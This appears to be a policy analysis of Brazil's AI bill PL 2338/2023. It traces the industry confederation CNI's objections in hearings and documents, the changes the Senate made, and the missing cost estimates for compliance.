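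The bill is less clear about an inspection system that the factory's own engineers build. Article 4 defines a supplier as someone who develops AI to put it on the market or use it in a service they provide. A factory that checks its own panels arguably does neither, so it may not have to do the preliminary assessment, which article 13 assigns only to suppliers.

The bill classes the CV tool as high-risk. Its supplier and the furniture maker must both carry out an impact assessment, but the bill does not specify how they should divide the work. They must also test the tool, keep logs and control for bias. Applicants have a right to know beforehand that the firm uses AI, and rejected applicants can ask for an explanation and for human review of the decision.

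Suppose the tool marks down women because its supplier trained it on past hiring decisions that favoured men. Because liability is strict, the supplier and the furniture maker would each pay according to their part in the harm, however careful they had been. The furniture maker might argue that the supplier alone caused the harm, but article 28 does not say whether a supplier counts as a "third party" for this defence. Good testing could reduce any administrative fine, which for this firm could reach R$4 million per infraction, but it would not cancel the compensation.

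## What CNI said once the bill was filed

CNI's earliest documented criticism of the bill came on 1 July 2024, almost 14 months after Pacheco filed it, when Jefferson Gomes told the temporary committee that Brazil was "de longe" (by far) the most restrictive of 37 countries. He complained of restrictions and blocked projects rather than costs. CNI complained explicitly about burden in August 2025, when Rodrigo Pastl Pontes listed "alta oneração" (roughly, a heavy cost burden) among the bill's consequences in a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies. No CNI statement on the bill from 2023 has been found.

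### The gap in 2023

CNI might be expected to state its position in its yearly legislative agenda, but it launched the 2023 edition in March, before the bill existed. At the launch, Pereira (2023), the Chamber's first vice-president, said that CNI had consulted 139 organisations for it. The 2024 edition is more likely to contain an early objection. CNI launched it on 19 March 2024 (Congresso Nacional, 2024), so an objection there would make CNI's first known criticism about three months earlier, but there would still be none from 2023.

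State federations also circulate bulletins on new bills, with summaries supplied by CNI. The Paraná federation's bulletin of 25 May 2023 (Fiep, 2023) doesn't list PL 2338/2023. The omission means little, because the bulletin's new ordinary bills start at PL 2477 and an earlier issue would have covered Pacheco's bill.

CNI was also absent from the committee's 2023 hearings. Senado Federal lists ABDI, an industrial development agency, among the speakers at the 1 November session on industry, but ABDI does not represent CNI.

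CNI may still have objected in private. CNI's lawyer, Christina Aires, told the committee in September 2024 that CNI had raised its worry about scientific and technological development "em todas as manifestações" (in all its statements) and with senators. She gave no dates and was referring to only one of her objections.

### Letters from other business groups

Other associations criticised the bill earlier. In a November 2023 letter published by ABES (2023), business groups warned that it would make Brazil's rules among the strictest in the world. The letter's heading does not name CNI. Its signatories wanted central principles, with rules written by each sector's regulator and no fixed risk categories. They pointed out that the civil aviation agency had issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances since 2006, and asked whether it was not the best body to regulate AI in aviation. That figure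 shows the agency's experience, but it does not suggest that sector regulation is light. CNI's 2022 position differed from the letter's in accepting early duties for high-risk systems.

Thirty-six organisations signed another open letter, *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*. The letter is undated, but it refers to PL 21/2020 as still pending, so it predates the Senate's vote in December 2024. The signatories advised Congress to wait for better evidence before passing a general, prescriptive law, and to analyse the regulatory impact before any vote. CNI did not sign, but some manufacturers' associations did, including Abinee (electrical and electronic goods) and Interfarma (pharmaceuticals).

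The letter's signatories argued that existing law already protects people, and cited the consumer code's strict liability as an example. CNI had asked for fault-based liability, so the letter does not reliably reflect its views on liability.

CNI also did not sign Brasscom's letter of 3 December 2024 on copyright, *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil*. The 22 signatories objected to a late version of the Senate text that made developers pay for content used to train commercial models. They wanted the committee to drop the copyright rules or allow training unless the rights holder opted out.

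### Gomes's testimony in July 2024

Gomes was a director at Senai, the industrial training service in CNI's system, and spoke for CNI. Senator Marcos Pontes, who chaired the hearing, explained in Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião* (2024) that it concerned an intermediate text by the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, so CNI's representative was not commenting on the bill as filed. Pontes had proposed a looser alternative, but credited the rapporteur with better provisions on sandboxes and support for Brazilian AI.

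Jefferson Gomes argued that Brazil was unlikely to produce AI chips or leading applications. Its 247,000 manufacturers with more than five employees would therefore have to compete as early users, and they would lose that advantage if a law slowed adoption. Gomes was building on Sagazio's 2022 argument, but his criticism was harsher. He said that the text before the committee would block every project on one of his slides.

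Gomes gave the example of a company in Santa Catarina that makes gears for starter motors. He said its product would disappear within five years and it would need AI to find another business. He also described driverless tractors for ageing farmers who cannot find workers. But he did not name the article that would stop either project. High-risk systems remained lawful under the text, so "blocked" could only mean that the extra duties would make a project too expensive. He gave no figure for the added expense.

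His ranking of 37 countries has a similar problem, because he did not explain how he measured restrictiveness. He mentioned a white paper by 650 business leaders and CNI on the bill's restrictions, but cited no findings from it. When he described what held companies back in projects with the World Economic Forum, he named poor training, weak organisation and the age of chief executives, but not regulation.

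Gomes also endorsed the testimony of Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the AI startup Talisman, who had been more specific about the burden. Costa-Ribeiro said an engineer would have to spend at least 30% of their time explaining their work, whatever the type of model, but he gave no source. His better example was that the text required a preliminary assessment even of a program that distinguishes cats from dogs.

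Rodrigo Scotti of Abria, an AI industry association, said that the Brazilian text had at least 69 obligations, compared with 39 in the European Union's AI law. CNI did not make this claim, which was based on a count by the research institute ITS Rio. Such a count gives a short notice the same weight as a full impact assessment.

Ana Bialer, a consultant to the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo, made a more useful comparison with European law, which exempts some systems on its high-risk list, for instance if they only prepare material for a human decision. The Brazilian text let a firm ask for an exemption but gave the authorities no criteria for granting one, so it was stricter on this point. This partly supports Gomes's claim, but not his whole ranking.

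### Aires's testimony in September 2024

Two months later the committee was considering a revised report, which now excluded systems from the high-risk category if they did not decide the outcome. Courtney Lang of the American technology group ITI welcomed this change at the hearing on 4 September. Aires wanted the report to go further, and Senado Federal's *22ª Reunião* (2024) records CNI's fullest argument about the bill.

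Her main example was software that lets machines communicate with each other. She said such systems are already common in factories, and that many use no personal data and never interact with people. Governance duties, she argued, would make them more expensive without protecting anyone's fundamental rights. She was repeating CNI's 2022 request to limit early duties to high-risk systems, but with a much clearer example of what to exclude. Her example doesn't settle whether the duties should apply to a machine that could injure a worker.

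Aires also objected that the law would regulate AI from its conception. The text exempted systems built exclusively for research and development, and she wanted it to exempt the development of any system until it reached the market. Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer on the same panel, argued that developers run tests to find errors, so a law should not punish them for the errors they find. This is a strong argument for exempting laboratory work, but a manufacturer that builds its own hiring tool never puts it on the market, so an exemption would have to end when a firm starts using or selling a system.

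Aires asked for exhaustive lists of high-risk uses and for preliminary assessments only in doubtful cases. Patricia Peck, a lawyer who spoke in July, had explained that an open list worries investors because AI projects take years to pay off and a regulator might reclassify one halfway through. However, Aires also complained that a statute cannot keep up with technology that changes weekly. An exhaustive list in the law would have the same weakness, since Congress would have to amend it whenever a use became dangerous or turned out to be harmless.

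Her position on regulators was more detailed than CNI's one-line request in 2022 to avoid new authorities. She said a single authority would lack the staff and money to oversee everyone, and might treat similar products differently from existing agencies. She wanted the more specialised agency to prevail where powers overlapped, and the body with the most expertise to oversee sectors without a regulator. CNI had left open in 2022 who would oversee those sectors. Her proposal begins to answer that question, but doesn't identify the agency for a particular sector, such as furniture making.

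Aires repeated the request for regulated self-regulation and wanted the bill to state more explicitly where it would apply. Neither she nor Gomes repeated CNI's request for fault-based liability in their speeches.

### What the Senate changed

According to Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, the committee's earlier attempt to vote failed because of opposition from the right and lobbying by technology companies and CNI. In the Senate's record, the only reason given for the July postponement is a senator's request. In early December, after the rapporteur presented a new version on 28 November, Brasil de Fato again named CNI among the bill's opponents, alongside Google and Meta. These reports are good evidence that CNI resisted the bill in late 2024, but they cannot show how much influence its lobbying had.

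The Senate moved closer to CNI's position on several points. The last column of the table is based on the summary of the approved text in CNI's *Agenda Legislativa da Indústria 2026* (2026).

| Subject | CNI's request in 2022 | CNI in 2024 | Text the Senate approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Voluntary standards below high risk | Only in doubtful cases | Optional, with incentives; a sector authority can require it |
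| High-risk uses | Clear criteria | An exhaustive list | A list, plus criteria for adding uses after consultation and impact analysis |
| Regulators | No new authority | The most specialised agency prevails | Sector agencies regulate and punish; the data protection authority (ANPD) coordinates and fills gaps |
| Self-regulation | Sectors supervise compliance | A more explicit role in the law | Voluntary associations can promote and ensure good practice |
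| Innovation | Funding and sandboxes | No regulation of development before market entry | Simplified regimes for innovation in production and industrial-policy priorities |

Making the assessment optional removes much of the objection about cats and dogs. CNI did not get the exhaustive list it wanted, but it made gains on the question of regulators, since the ANPD already exists and has only residual powers where a sector agency has jurisdiction. Brasil de Fato (2024) reports that self-regulation bodies have a place in the new governance system.

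Some obligations grew in the approved text, which includes governance measures for generative and general-purpose AI and requires developers to disclose their use of protected works and pay for them. Rights holders can refuse to let their works be used. There are exceptions for non-commercial use in research, journalism and education, but these do not help a company training a model to sell. Musicians and actors attended the Senate vote to defend the copyright rules, so business was not the only group pressing senators for changes.

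### CNI's position on the Senate text

On 25 March 2025, eight days after the bill went to the Chamber, CNI launched an agenda that listed the bill among 14 priorities. Congresso em Foco (2025) describes what the bill does but not CNI's position on it, so the bill's place on the list shows only that CNI considered it important.

Pastl Pontes (2025) is more critical in his August slides, *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema PL 2.338/2023*. By then the Chamber had the Senate's text. He repeats several of Aires's objections: the bill covers development as well as use, does not clearly exclude low-risk systems, defines high risk too vaguely, and leaves the powers of the central authority and sector agencies unclear. He also calls the regulatory load disproportionate, especially for startups and small firms.

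He added three objections that were not in CNI's 2024 speeches. He said the copyright rules could make Brazilian AI unviable and increase dependence on foreign systems, and that new user rights would lead to lawsuits. He also objected that the bill borrowed the principles of precaution and prevention from environmental law, where he thought they belonged.

Pastl Pontes proposed regulating only high-risk and prohibited uses. He wanted fewer impact assessments, and lighter rules for off-the-shelf software and for AI inside products that other rules already cover. This follows CNI's 2022 request to avoid duplication. He had moved further from CNI's original position on the central authority, accepting one that only coordinated. He also wanted each firm's responsibilities to depend on its role in the supply chain, which addresses the concern behind CNI's earlier liability request without asking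 for a fault rule.

CNI was warmer in its 2026 agenda, calling the Senate text more balanced than the original and less restrictive, bureaucratic and centralised. This comparison, made about three years after the bill was filed, is also CNI's clearest documented judgement of the original version. CNI credited the Senate with reducing legal uncertainty from overlapping rules, whereas Pastl Pontes had listed overlapping powers as a defect of the same text. They can both be right if the Senate reduced the problem without solving it. CNI still insisted that the final law should not severely limit the development or use of AI.

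### The evidence for a burden

CNI has explained how the bill could burden industry, but it did not estimate the cost in these speeches and documents. On a single slide, Pastl Pontes listed higher costs, capital flight, emigration of skilled workers and technological delay, but he gave no amounts and did not say how likely each was. Neither he nor Gomes nor Aires used an example company to show which duties the bill would impose and how many hours they would take.

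The most convincing argument is that repeating assessments for many harmless systems is costly, but this argument was much stronger against the bill as filed than against the Senate text.

The examples on the slides show how hard it is to decide which uses to regulate. One is a camera system that detects when a driver is falling asleep, shown with a mining truck. Delay or extra cost could keep a device that saves lives out of the cab. But the same camera watches a worker's face throughout a shift, and an employer could use the results to discipline the worker. CNI's proposal to regulate uses rather than technology makes sense here, but it would not necessarily leave this system unregulated.

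The concern for small firms is that compliance has a fixed cost. Scotti argued in July 2024 that only large companies would have the time and money to meet the governance requirements. CGI.br points to two articles of the Senate text that address this. Article 67 calls for different criteria for small firms and startups that help develop Brazil's technology industry, and article 73 calls for simplified regimes for cases such as research in production. Regulators still have to write those rules, so firms cannot yet know how much relief they will get.

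Supporters of regulation dispute that it only slows firms down. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) presents it as a route to responsible use that can also encourage innovation and prevent systems from reproducing discrimination. SEESP, an engineers' union, made the opposite complaint to CNI's about the Senate text in late 2024. It thought worker protection was still rudimentary and wanted union representatives in the governance system. Neither argument refutes a claim about compliance costs, but both identify harms that an estimate of those costs would leave out.

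The lack of a specific legal framework also creates legal uncertainty for business and makes it harder to adopt AI safely, according to an August 2025 study of the Senate text by FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais. To weigh that uncertainty against the cost of compliance, Congress would need the kind of impact analysis that the 36 organisations had requested, with separate figures for a machine-to-machine system, a hiring tool and a small AI supplier.
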